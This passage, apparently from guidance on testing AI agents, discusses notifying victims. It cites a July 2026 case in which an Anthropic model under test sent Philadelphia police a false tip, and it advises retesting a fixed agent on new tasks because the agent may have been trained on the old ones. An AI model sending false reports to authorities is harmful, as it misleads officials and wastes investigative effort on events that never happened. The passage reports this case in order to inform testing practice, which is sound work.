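If the group finds that the agent has affected a real person or organisation, it should change the plan and tell the victim immediately. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the October guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed, and a case in Philadelphia supports the complaint. In July 2026 an Anthropic model under test sent the city's police a false tip. The company noticed in late September. The police learned of it in early October and criticised the delay, during which officers could have been investigating something that never happened.

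When the developer announces a fix, the group should retest the agent on 500 new tasks, because the developer may have trained it on the old ones. A drop from 15 cases to 11 could easily be luck, while a drop to 3 would be fairly good evidence that the agent had improved.
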